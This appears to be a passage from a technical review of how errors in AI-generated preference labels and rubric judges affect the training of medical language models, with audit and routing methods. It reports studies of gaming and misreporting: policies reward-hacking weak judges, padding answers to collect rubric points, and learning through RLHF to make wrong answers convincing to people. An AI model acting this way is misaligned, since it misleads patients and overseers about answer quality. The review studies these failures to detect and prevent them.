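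When Naeem and colleagues tested six models, Patho-R1 came first on multiple-choice questions and fifth on open ones. This would fit a reward that taught it to select answers but not to explain them. However, they scored the open answers by word overlap, six models are too few to show a reliable pattern, and earlier stages of training also shaped how Patho-R1 writes. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who trained Patho-R1 further in *TeamPath*, mention garbled output from the original model. For their own reasoning examples, they used templates generated with OpenAI's o4-mini and had pathologists at Yale check the quality.

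### Artificial errors and real ones

The methods differ in what they offer a policy to learn:

| Method | What guarantees the label | What a policy can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | Two opposite prompts, a masked image or swapped terms | To write fuller answers and avoid the constructed faults | Its own misdiagnoses, which may appear in preferred answers |
| MMedPO | The dataset's reference answer | To correct its clear mistakes and rely more on the image | Subtle errors, if the rejected answers are too blatant |
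| *PathOPEN* | The pathologist who wrote both answers | To reject mistakes that a pathologist finds plausible | Diseases outside 157 cases |
| Clinicians' choices with a selection model | A model that imitates clinicians | Which questions and answers clinicians find useful | Errors that the imitating model overlooks |
| CheXalign | A metric and a radiologist's report | To report the findings that the metric recognises | Whatever the metric overlooks |
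| Patho-R1 | A known correct option | To choose correctly | Whether its reasoning fits the image |

An artificial error may be much easier to spot than the errors a policy makes by itself. EAGLE's training record is some evidence of this. The policy's implied score (the quantity $s_\theta$ in the DPO formula) was higher for the preferred answer in 53% of pairs after 10 training steps and in 89% after 100. By then, the average score of the preferred answers had barely changed, at 0.03, but the average for the rejected answers had fallen to −6.7, so the policy had learned almost entirely by making the rejected answers less likely.

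Ding and colleagues take the widening gap as evidence that the reliability of the rejected answers hardly matters. But the gap would also widen if the policy had only learned to recognise answers written to a low-quality prompt. In 100 steps, a model seems unlikely to learn much new pathology but quite likely to pick up a difference in style. The loss was small when random noise replaced the tumour votes and term swaps, which also suggests that the policy learned style.

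MMedPO comes closer to the policy's real errors because it samples most of its candidate false answers from the policy. The reference answer shows that these answers are wrong. The method needs a reference for every question, so it can't be used on new images that no expert has described.

A subtle error is also harder to construct than an obvious one. To turn a correct report on the skin lesion into a plausible but wrong one, the writer has to know that pathologists can mistake a basal cell carcinoma for a trichoepithelioma and which features separate them. A program that swaps in a random diagnosis will usually produce something no pathologist would consider. Pairs built this way don't need a judge, but making them difficult enough to teach diagnosis still requires much of the specialist knowledge that a general-purpose judge lacks.

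## What training does with wrong labels

Some labels will be wrong whether a judge picks the winning answer or a program constructs the losing one. The harm depends less on how many labels are wrong than on which ones. Training can tolerate a surprisingly large share of random errors, but when errors recur on one kind of case, the policy learns something false about that kind of case.

### Random errors

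Suppose experts would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$. An annotator reports the expert choice but flips it with probability $e$, regardless of the case. A label then favours A if the experts chose A and the annotator did not flip the choice, or if they chose B and it did:

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, the result is 0.74, so most labels still favour A. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the noise does:

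$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The margin over an even split shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$, here 0.6. As long as $e$ is below one half, the factor is positive and most labels still favour the answer that experts prefer. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two hidden scores falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. A reward model fitted to these labels would underestimate how much better A is, but it would still rank A first.

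The price is more data. Random fluctuation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller margin takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many:

| Share of labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed, compared with none flipped | 1.6× | 2.8× | 6.3× | 25× | 100× |

These factors apply to close pairs. For a lopsided pair such as $p = 0.9$, a flip rate of 20% multiplies the number of labels needed by nearly 6, though such pairs need few labels to begin with. The extra labels can be for similar pairs rather than the same pair, since a policy learns from both.

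Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use an equivalent formula for chatbot users who choose between replies from two models. They call the shrinking factor the user's attentiveness, which is 1 for someone who follows the preferences of the wider population and 0 for someone who picks at random. They also show that a developer can't work out a user's attentiveness from that user's labels alone. If 60% of the labels favour one model, the user may be fully attentive and that model slightly better, or the model may always be better and the user's attentiveness only 0.2. To tell these cases apart, Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples to estimate how often one model really wins.

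### How much noise training tolerates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulated how noisy preference labels affect DPO. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct. A much smaller policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired the answers at random, labelled the pairs with a chosen error rate and trained the policy on them. For both Reddit post summaries and helpful dialogue, they counted how often the reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the starting model's.

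At error rates below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did harm only when the labels were completely random. The formula predicts roughly this steep a loss near 50%.

By the estimates in the section on law, finance and science, an AI annotator would mislabel about a third of the pairs in dietetics or scientific literature. If those errors were random, training on the labels should still improve the policy. But Gao and colleagues tested only three kinds of noise. In one, every label had the same chance of being flipped, and in the other two, errors were more likely when the two answers were close in quality. None of the three favoured long answers or made errors more common for one disease than another, so the results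 don't cover an annotator with a consistent bias.

Discarding pairs with low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of noise. Keeping the policy closer to its starting point did not reduce the damage, and neither did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

### Errors that recur on one kind of case

Take an invented example. An annotator labels pairs of answers about skin lesions, of which 80% show a common disease and 20% a rare one. It labels 95% of the common cases correctly but only 30% of the rare ones, because it tends to mistake the rare disease for the common one. Its overall accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.82$. Compare it with an annotator that is right 82% of the time on every kind of case:

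| | Recurring errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on common cases | 95% | 82% |
| Accuracy on rare cases | 30% | 82% |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Most labels on common cases favour | The right answer | The right answer |
| Most labels on rare cases favour | The wrong answer | The right answer |

On the rare cases, $e$ is 0.7 for the annotator with recurring errors, so the factor $1-2e$ is −0.4 and the order of the answers reverses. A policy that can distinguish the two diseases will learn to give the wrong answer for the rare one. More labels of the same kind make this worse. If a majority of independent labels decided each rare case, the result would be right 30% of the time with one label and about 8% of the time with eleven.

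An overall agreement score would not distinguish these two annotators. Real annotators also make errors mostly in one direction, as GPT-5 and Gemini did in *DALPHIN*. In the tumour board study, GPT-4o failed on every partially supported drug, a more extreme result than in the invented example.

Methods for noisy labels can backfire here. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss for a known flip rate. If $\ell$ is the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and $\tilde{\ell}$ the loss with the two answers swapped, the corrected loss is

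$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell - e\,\tilde{\ell}}{1-2e}$$

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on correct labels. But if a developer applies the correction to the invented annotator's labels using its overall error rate of 18%, the result is wrong for the rare cases. Only 30% of those labels are correct, and the corrected loss has the same average as if only 19% were, because $(0.30 - 0.18)/0.64 \approx 0.19$. The correction amplifies whatever the majority of labels favour, and here the majority is wrong. A developer who knew that 70% of the labels on rare cases were wrong could reverse them, but finding that out requires someone who can recognise the rare disease.

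Filtering by confidence has a similar weakness. If the annotator gives its mistakes high confidence, the filter keeps them, and it may discard the rare cases that the annotator labelled correctly but with low confidence. Cai and Li's model can't represent such an annotator, because it doesn't allow attentiveness to fall below zero. *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs* (2025) instead uses several models to label pairs of passages from the same dialogue, but its advantage over ordinary training also depends on an assumption about how the models err.

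### When training finds the judge's errors

A judge that scores new answers throughout training can do more harm than a fixed set of labels, because the policy can drift towards answers the judge overrates.

The classic demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They treated one reward model's scores as the truth and trained other reward models, called proxies, on its labels. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the first model's score rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a particular flaw.

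*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found the same pattern in medical training. A policy with 7 billion parameters learned from rubric verdicts from either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b. On the policy's answers before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to the judge used in training, and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three frontier models rejected.

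That share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. Part of the initial 39% is to be expected, because a criterion that flips from "not met" to "met" is more likely than average to be a judging error even if the policy has learned nothing. The rise is better evidence that training pushed the policy towards the judge's mistakes. An 83% agreement rate measured before training did little to predict this. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving.

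Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They passed criteria that an answer met only in part, gave an answer credit for statements it only implied, and accepted the right general topic in place of a specific claim. If a report on the skin lesion mentions only the nests, such a judge might still award it the points for mentioning the clefts. A policy could then earn those points without learning to look for clefts.

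### Correct verdicts, wrong reward

Medical training with a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, solved only part of the problem. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for concision. The researchers suspect that the rubrics gave too much credit for including information and too little for avoiding errors.

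*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to how points are added up. As in the sodium bicarbonate example, minor points can outweigh a serious fault, and the policy learned to exploit this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage was the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness was the score on criteria that practising clinicians had written and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

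| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be met in full | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a disqualifying fault | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the summed scores raised coverage by about five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the clinicians' two criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. Answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

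The researchers traced the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by leaving out the most important advice and naming a relevant item, even if the judge marked every criterion correctly.

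Grouping the criteria reduces this incentive. If an answer has to meet all four criteria in a group, it gets no points for meeting three easy ones and missing the hard one. Grouping didn't remove the problem, though. The groups' points still add up, and all the trained policies in the table remained less appropriate than the untrained model. A policy that imitated the example answers supplied with the training data did better, with an appropriateness score of 66.3, so the medical questions themselves probably didn't cause the decline.

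An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the clinicians' criteria, so the scores in the table are not clinicians' own judgments. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also preferred the untrained model's medical answers 66% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna preferred them 94% of the time. The effect also depends on the field. The same training method improved creative writing, according to both judges' preferences, while medicine had the largest loss of appropriateness of the four domains tested.

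Other researchers have tried to reduce the reward for padding. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), medical policies trained with ordinary yes-or-no criteria earned higher training rewards than policies that lost credit for incorrect content (about 0.79 against 0.75), but with the same rubrics they averaged lower on medical tests (49.3 against 51.5). *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a reward for precision to the usual reward for coverage, which raised a combined measure of the two from 28.8% to 38.6% on medical questions. In the same experiments, preference-based rewards gave higher precision than rubric-coverage rewards but much lower coverage, so replacing rubrics with preference labels may reduce padding but cause more omissions.

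Models can exploit a reward even when it is based on a known correct answer. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), small models learned to answer medical questions without the required reasoning or in the wrong format. Penalising these two behaviours made them less common while accuracy stayed good. The penalties were easy to specify because neither requires any medical knowledge to describe.

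### When the evaluator shares the blind spot

A developer may not notice the damage if the same family of models supplies the training reward and grades the finished policy. A judge that overlooks an omission, such as the missing warning about falling weights, won't penalise it in training or report it in the final evaluation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured part of this effect. The training rewards came from ByteDance's Doubao-mini. Scores from a judge in the same family also showed a fall in appropriateness, but a smaller one than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores showed. The share of the clinicians' criteria on which the Doubao judge passed answers that DeepSeek failed rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterwards. The policy had apparently moved towards answers that one model family passes and another fails. DeepSeek may be wrong about some of them, but the growing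 gap would be hard to explain if training had simply made the answers better.

The same doubt applies to the HealthBench gains reported by Gunjal and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and evaluation. GPT-4o-mini was the weaker judge in the reward-hacking experiments. A judge from another company is a better check, but general-purpose models from different companies also share errors, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the models on its own panel may share them too.

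Tests with fixed answers don't need a judge. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, training with added-up points lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 65.2% to 62.6% and left an 8-billion-parameter model's score almost unchanged. The trained models had lost little of the knowledge that exams measure. Most of the damage was in what they told patients, which an answer key can't measure.

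### Training on expert labels and on AI labels

The direct way to measure how much worse AI labels make a policy would be to train two copies of it on the same pairs, one with experts' labels and one with an AI annotator's. Experts would then compare the two copies' answers without knowing which copy produced each. Several medical studies include parts of this experiment.

In *Aligning large language models with radiologists by reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, Qi, Shi and colleagues (2025) used 94,844 chest CT reports from their hospital. As an annotator, Alibaba's Qwen agreed with a radiologist 77.9% of the time on average when both ranked different versions of the "impression", the short summary at the end of a report. Preference training improved the model's precision by 2.56%, recall by 1.77% and F1 by 1.13%. Qi and colleagues conclude that AI could replace humans in giving this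 kind of feedback, but a gain over the model without preference training doesn't rule out a larger gain from a radiologist's rankings. The measures also compare texts, so they can miss a clinically important error.

*Hippocrates* (2024) describes a medical model trained on 15,258 preference samples labelled by GPT-4 at a reported cost of $120. The candidate answers to each patient's question came from a doctor, ChatGPT and a medical chatbot. The paper suggests that GPT-4 can mimic doctors' preferences well enough to make costly annotation by doctors unnecessary. *IIMedGPT* (2025) used more expensive human labels. Doctors and medical postgraduates labelled about 15,000 samples, putting safety first, professionalism second and fluency third, and a medical expert settled their disagreements. The two projects used different data, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of the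 labels.

Work on medical consultations has tested a compromise in which physicians supply the procedure and a program or model applies it. *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models* (2024) scored dialogues by rules taken from a physician's flowchart. It reports 17.6% better diagnostic accuracy than its baseline and better results than conventional training on human feedback. Dou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Exploring LLM-based Data Synthesis Strategies for Medical Consultation Preference Alignment*, used AI feedback to reduce the need for medical experts. They found that flowcharts conveyed physicians' preferences effectively to the annotating model, and that the resulting labels led to better performance in simulated patient examinations than other AI labelling methods did. These results favour AI labels guided by experts over unguided ones, but they don't show how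 far either falls short of physicians' own labels.

### Whether a policy can outgrow its labels

A student can sometimes do better than a teacher who makes mistakes, and there is evidence that models can too. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones. They measured how much of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels the student closed:

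$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here each $a$ is an accuracy. If the weak annotator is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered about that much on standard language tasks when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, probably because it already had most of the relevant knowledge from earlier training. It could learn from the weak labels which task to perform, and many of the errors in them followed no pattern that it could easily learn.

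This is a serious objection to the idea that a policy simply inherits its annotator's faults. A policy that already knows what a trichoepithelioma looks like might treat a few wrong labels as noise. But the students recovered much less of the gap when they learned to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to preference labelling. Burns and colleagues also warn that future annotators' errors may be easier to imitate than those in their experiments, and always choosing the more common diagnosis is a very easy pattern to imitate.

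Most medical experiments also lack what the effect depends on, a policy that knows more than its annotator. In the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled images for a far smaller policy, which is unlikely to know more pathology than GPT-4o.

Using a larger policy did not protect against a live judge's errors either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* repeated the medical training with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of wrongly credited new criteria again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Knowing the right answer may not help in this setting, because the policy earns more reward for an answer that the judge wrongly accepts.

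### From measured harm to likely harm

The medical rubric experiments show that training can raise an answer's training score while independent AI judges rate the answer worse. The claim that a pathology model trained on AI labels misses more cancers is an inference from the one-sided errors that general-purpose models make on slides and from how training responds to such errors. The rubric experiments don't demonstrate it. EAGLE's decline after its third round doesn't settle the question, because overfitting could also explain that decline. A direct test would be to train policies on labels with a known excess of benign verdicts and count the cancers they miss on slides with confirmed diagnoses.

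The evidence that training can make wrong answers more persuasive comes from outside medicine. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human feedback and had people check the models' answers under time pressure. People approved wrong answers to questions about long texts and programming problems more often after the models were trained, though the models had become no better at the tasks. An AI annotator that rewards detail and fluency could have the same effect on a medical model trained on its labels. It is uncertain whether clinicians would be as easily misled, since they know more about the subject but may have just as little time.

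A loss of expressed uncertainty would be harder to notice. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before post-training, but less closely afterwards. This result concerns probabilities, so a loss of cautious wording in clinical answers is a further inference. That inference is plausible if annotators share GPT-4o's failing in the tumour board study, because their labels would then not reward a policy for suitably cautious answers.

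## Dividing the labelling between models and experts

Labelling errors that recur on one kind of case do the most damage in training, and usually only an expert can find them. Experts can't label everything, so a developer has to choose which pairs to send them and how far to trust the model's labels on the rest.

### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues at Google estimated in 2023 that an AI label for a pair of Reddit summaries cost about 6 US cents and a human label 67 cents at the rates of a general labelling service. GPT-4's preference labels for Hippocrates cost less than 1 cent per sample.

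Expert time is much more expensive. The financial professionals in the study by Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to write each question and its reference answer. Choosing between two finished answers should be quicker, but if each choice took a pathologist five minutes, 10,000 pairs would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. A set the size of EAGLE's, with 150,000 pairs, would take about six years.

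One expert label per item may not be enough either. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged whether 19,000 very short answers were correct. They gave about 53,000 ratings, nearly three per answer, and 2% of the answers still had no majority verdict.

### Sending selected pairs to experts

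Routing means letting the model label most pairs and sending experts the ones it is likely to get wrong. The gain depends on how well the developer can predict the errors. Suppose the invented annotator from the section on training, which is right on 95% of common cases and 30% of rare ones, labels 800 common cases and 200 rare ones. It mislabels 40 of the common cases and 140 of the rare ones. If the budget covers 200 expert labels and the experts make no mistakes, having them relabel 200 random pairs leaves 144 wrong labels on average, while having them relabel the rare cases leaves 40.

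Finding the rare cases is the hard part, because this annotator mistakes the rare disease for the common one. Its labels won't identify them, and its confidence may not either. A hospital archive with confirmed diagnoses could identify them, as could a classifier trained for the purpose.

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a routing system for product data in online retail. It estimates which items a model can label directly, which would benefit from longer reasoning, and which neither method handles reliably. People review the last group, and their labels help improve the system. Longer reasoning would probably help less in pathology, since it can't supply a detail that the model failed to detect. The router must also be recalibrated whenever the models change.

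*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on data for reward models, offers some evidence that human guidance improves AI preference labels. In two comparisons, labels from a model alone matched the original human labels 75% and 63% of the time, while labels from a model with human guidance matched them 87% and 77% of the time. The labelled pairs were not specialist material, and the paper notes that its annotators may not have been experts in every kind of mathematics and coding problem.

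The same project found that reward models tend to learn irrelevant patterns, such as text formatting, when the training pairs reflect opposite preferences. Routing could cause this problem if pathologists label the hard cases and prefer short answers, while a model labels the easy ones and prefers long answers. The policy may then learn to write briefly whenever a case looks hard. The pathologists and the model should therefore work from the same written criteria.

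Routing also makes it harder to measure the model's accuracy. Experts who see only the pairs flagged as suspicious will disagree with the model more often than they would on the whole set, and they will never see its errors on pairs that were not flagged. The developer therefore needs to send them a random sample of the remaining pairs too.

### Letting the annotator abstain

An annotator could do some of the routing itself by declining to judge when it lacks the knowledge. Philipp and colleagues tested whether models do this. Five language models filled the gap in each of 3,800 sentences from German medical flashcards, usually with a single term. The ten physicians and nine AI raters marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. All of them could see a reference answer. The table compares the average physician and five of the AI raters with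 the physicians' consensus:

| | Kappa with the consensus | Abstained on the easiest questions | Abstained on the hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.709 | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 5.3% | 7.5% |

The physicians' kappa compares each physician with the other nine, and their abstention rates are medians. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the consensus almost as well as a physician did. The task suits a model judge because it only requires comparing a short phrase with a reference. But Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the consensus on about 12% of answers and abstained on none of them. The two small models that abstained most were also the least accurate raters.

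The models should not necessarily have abstained as often as the physicians. Eight of the ten physicians worked in neurology departments, while the flashcards cover the general medical exam, so they had more reason to pass on questions outside their field than a model with broad medical knowledge does. The instructions also reserved abstention for a lack of expertise, not for doubt about a particular answer. Still, a developer who relied on these instructions to find wrong labels would have found very few.

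A better test is whether the model abstains where it would have been wrong. The developer ranks the labels by a measure of doubt, such as how far the verdict shifts when the two answers are swapped, and sends the most doubtful tenth to experts. If the error rate among the remaining labels hardly falls, the measure is not useful for deciding which labels experts should check. Philipp and colleagues recommend tests of this kind but did not run one.

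They also checked whether models favoured their own answers. Four of the five models that both answered and rated were 8 to 16 percentage points more lenient towards their own answers than raters from other model families were. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, was 4 points stricter. These gaps don't prove favouritism, because the calculation doesn't subtract a rater's general leniency. A model that passes too many answers regardless of their source would also appear to favour its own.

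### Several models instead of one

A developer can also have several models vote instead of relying on one model's uncertainty. Philipp and colleagues tested all 57 possible panels of three, five or seven models drawn from their seven best raters. The best panel had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. They chose that panel on the same 200 questions they used to measure it, which should have inflated its score, so the lack of any real gain is good evidence that voting added little here.

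Shared errors can explain why a vote adds so little. If three models are each wrong with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$P_{\text{ind}} = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

To allow for shared errors, Li and colleagues, who reviewed 49 studies of AI judges in healthcare, use

$$P = P_{\text{ind}} + r\,(p - P_{\text{ind}})$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the models' errors. One way to read this formula is that all three models behave like a single model in a share $r$ of cases and judge independently in the rest. On that reading, it also predicts what happens if experts decide every pair on which the models split. These are the results for models that are each wrong 15% of the time:

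| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label is wrong | 6.1% | 11.4% |
| Models split, so an expert decides | 38% | 15% |
| Wrong labels left after the experts' decisions | 0.3% | 9.1% |

Unanimous labels are almost always right if the models' errors are independent, but about one in nine is wrong if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. Because the models agree, the developer gets no warning of these mistakes. Li and colleagues chose 0.6 as a pessimistic value for models from one family. They based it on a finding that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, but that rate is not a correlation. Before paying for a panel, a developer can measure how often the models make the same errors on expert-labelled pairs. Models from different companies should share fewer errors, though they still share some.

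### Correcting AI labels with an expert sample

A small expert sample can also correct what a developer concludes from a large number of AI labels. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023 called prediction-powered inference. To estimate an average, it takes the AI's average over many pairs and adds the average difference between expert and AI on a random sample:

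$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - a_j)$$

Here $a$ is the AI's verdict on a pair and $h$ is the expert's, and each is either 1 or 0. The first sum covers $N$ pairs that only the AI has judged, and the second covers $n$ pairs that both have judged.

Suppose an AI judge picks a new policy's answer over the old one's in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, the judge picks the new answer 144 times (72%) and an expert picks it 124 times (62%). The judge's rate is 10 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

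The gain in precision depends on how often the AI and the expert agree. If they agreed on 80% of the 200 pairs, the 95% margin around the corrected figure would be about 6.1 points, only slightly narrower than the 6.7 points from the expert's labels alone. At 95% agreement, it would be about 3 points, roughly what 900 expert labels would give. At the agreement rates common in expert fields, the 10,000 AI labels would therefore add little precision to this estimate.

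The method corrects the average but leaves individual labels unchanged. An overall correction of 10 points could be zero on common cases and 50 points on rare cases that make up a fifth of the total, so each type of case needs its own expert sample. A developer can apply the same idea to training by calculating the loss on the AI labels, then adding the average change in loss when expert labels replace AI labels on the sample. With only a few hundred expert pairs, that correction is noisy, and the policy may memorise the pairs. *Meta-Router* (2025) addresses the related problem of choosing which language model should answer a query in healthcare and other expert fields. It combines scarce expert-quality data with plentiful but possibly biased preference data.

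### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

The alternative annotator test, described in the section on measurement, compares a model with each human annotator in turn by measuring how well each of the two agrees with the remaining annotators. The model wins if the person's lead in agreement is significantly smaller than a set margin. The suggested margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends using at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

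An allowance of 0.2 is generous. Suppose that on 100 items the left-out expert does better on 18, the model does better on 10, and they tie on 72. The expert's lead of 8 percentage points is statistically significantly below 20, so the model wins. If the result is the same for all three experts, the model passes the test. The allowance is larger for experts because their labels are costly and usually reliable, but this makes the test most lenient in fields where mistakes may matter most. The paper also advises considering the consequences of mistakes, and suggests that a high-stakes field could require the model to beat more than half of the annotators.

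Developers who can't recruit three experts can use a single-expert version, which tests whether the model matches the expert's labels better than non-experts do. Passing would show that the model is preferable to non-experts, but not that it can replace the expert.

The paper's results on images of skin lesions are a good reason to test each judgement separately. The 2024 models passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A combined score can hide such a difference. Omar and colleagues saw a similar effect with groups of annotators. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed against the whole pool of annotators, but only one passed against each of the pool's 13 demographic groups.

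Their version of the test needs about 100 items. However, human agreement in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs was below 0.2, the minimum they recommend for the test. These tests may therefore be hardest to interpret for preference labels.

### What MedJUDGE asks for

Replacement tests don't check for particular biases. Li and colleagues propose a broader set of requirements, called MedJUDGE, that become stricter as the risk to patients rises. The judge should come from a different model family than the system it grades. Its scores should vary by less than 5% when the order of the answers or the scoring scale changes, and their correlation with answer length should be below 0.2. Developers should first measure how well experts agree, adding experts until the agreement figure changes by less than 0.05. After deployment, they should retest the judge on fixed cases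 and whenever the model version changes.

Few of the 49 studies in the review met these requirements:

| Check | Studies that did it, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Any human expert involved | 36 |
| Order of the answers | 3 |
| Preference for its own model family | 2 |
| Performance across specialties | 2 |
| Length of the answers | 1 |
| Fairness across patient groups | 1 |
| Format of the scoring scale | 0 |
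| Minor errors told apart from dangerous ones | 0 |
| Stability over time | 0 |

Only 13 studies tested for any bias, and 27 used OpenAI's GPT models as their only judges. Many of the studies were small evaluations that never affected patients, so they didn't need every check. But three used the judge's scores for training, and Li and colleagues warn that errors shared by the judge and the model being trained can reinforce themselves in that setting.

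Li and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are proposals, and nobody has validated them on clinical tasks. But the order test is worth adopting because it requires only a second run and no experts. The judges in the German audit of hospital documents would probably fail it, since they changed at least 17% of their verdicts when the order changed.

### How many pairs to audit

Before training on AI labels, a developer can audit them by having experts label a random sample. The number of pairs needed to estimate an agreement rate $p$ to within a margin $d$, at 95% confidence, is

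$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For agreement of about 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 246 pairs. The developer needs that many pairs for each type of case they want to assess. If 20% of a random sample of 246 pairs show a rare disease, the margin for those 49 pairs is about 11 points.

For the skin lesion model, an audit could go like this:

1. A pathologist divides the cases into types, such as basal cell carcinoma, its benign look-alikes, pigmented lesions and inflammation. The division uses confirmed diagnoses, since the annotator's own labels may hide the cases it misreads.
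2. The developer draws 62 random pairs of each type, enough for a margin of 10 points. An annotator that is right only 30% of the time on one type will stand out at this stage.
3. Two pathologists label each pair separately, with the answers in random order, and a third decides when they differ. Their agreement with each other gives the developer something to compare the model's agreement with.
4. For types that look good enough, the developer extends the sample to 246 pairs. The rest go to experts, or to a judge with expert reference answers or rubrics.
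5. The developer repeats the audit whenever the annotator, its prompt or the mix of cases changes.

With four types, a full audit covers 984 pairs and needs at least 1,968 expert labels. At five minutes each, the labelling takes 164 hours, which is a lot for a small project but far less than labelling a training set would take.

Dangerous errors need a separate calculation because they may be rare. If the true error rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ pairs is $(1-q)^n$. For 300 pairs, this chance falls to 5% when $q$ is about 1%, so an annotator with a perfect result could still mislabel 500 pairs in 50,000. The 50 to 100 items recommended for a replacement test can miss even higher error rates. An annotator that calls 2% of cancers benign has a 13% chance of making no such error in 100 cancer cases.

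### Showing experts the model's verdict

Experiments on diagnosis suggest that showing experts the AI's label and asking them to correct it, in order to save time, would influence their answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Harder cases may explain some of this large gap.

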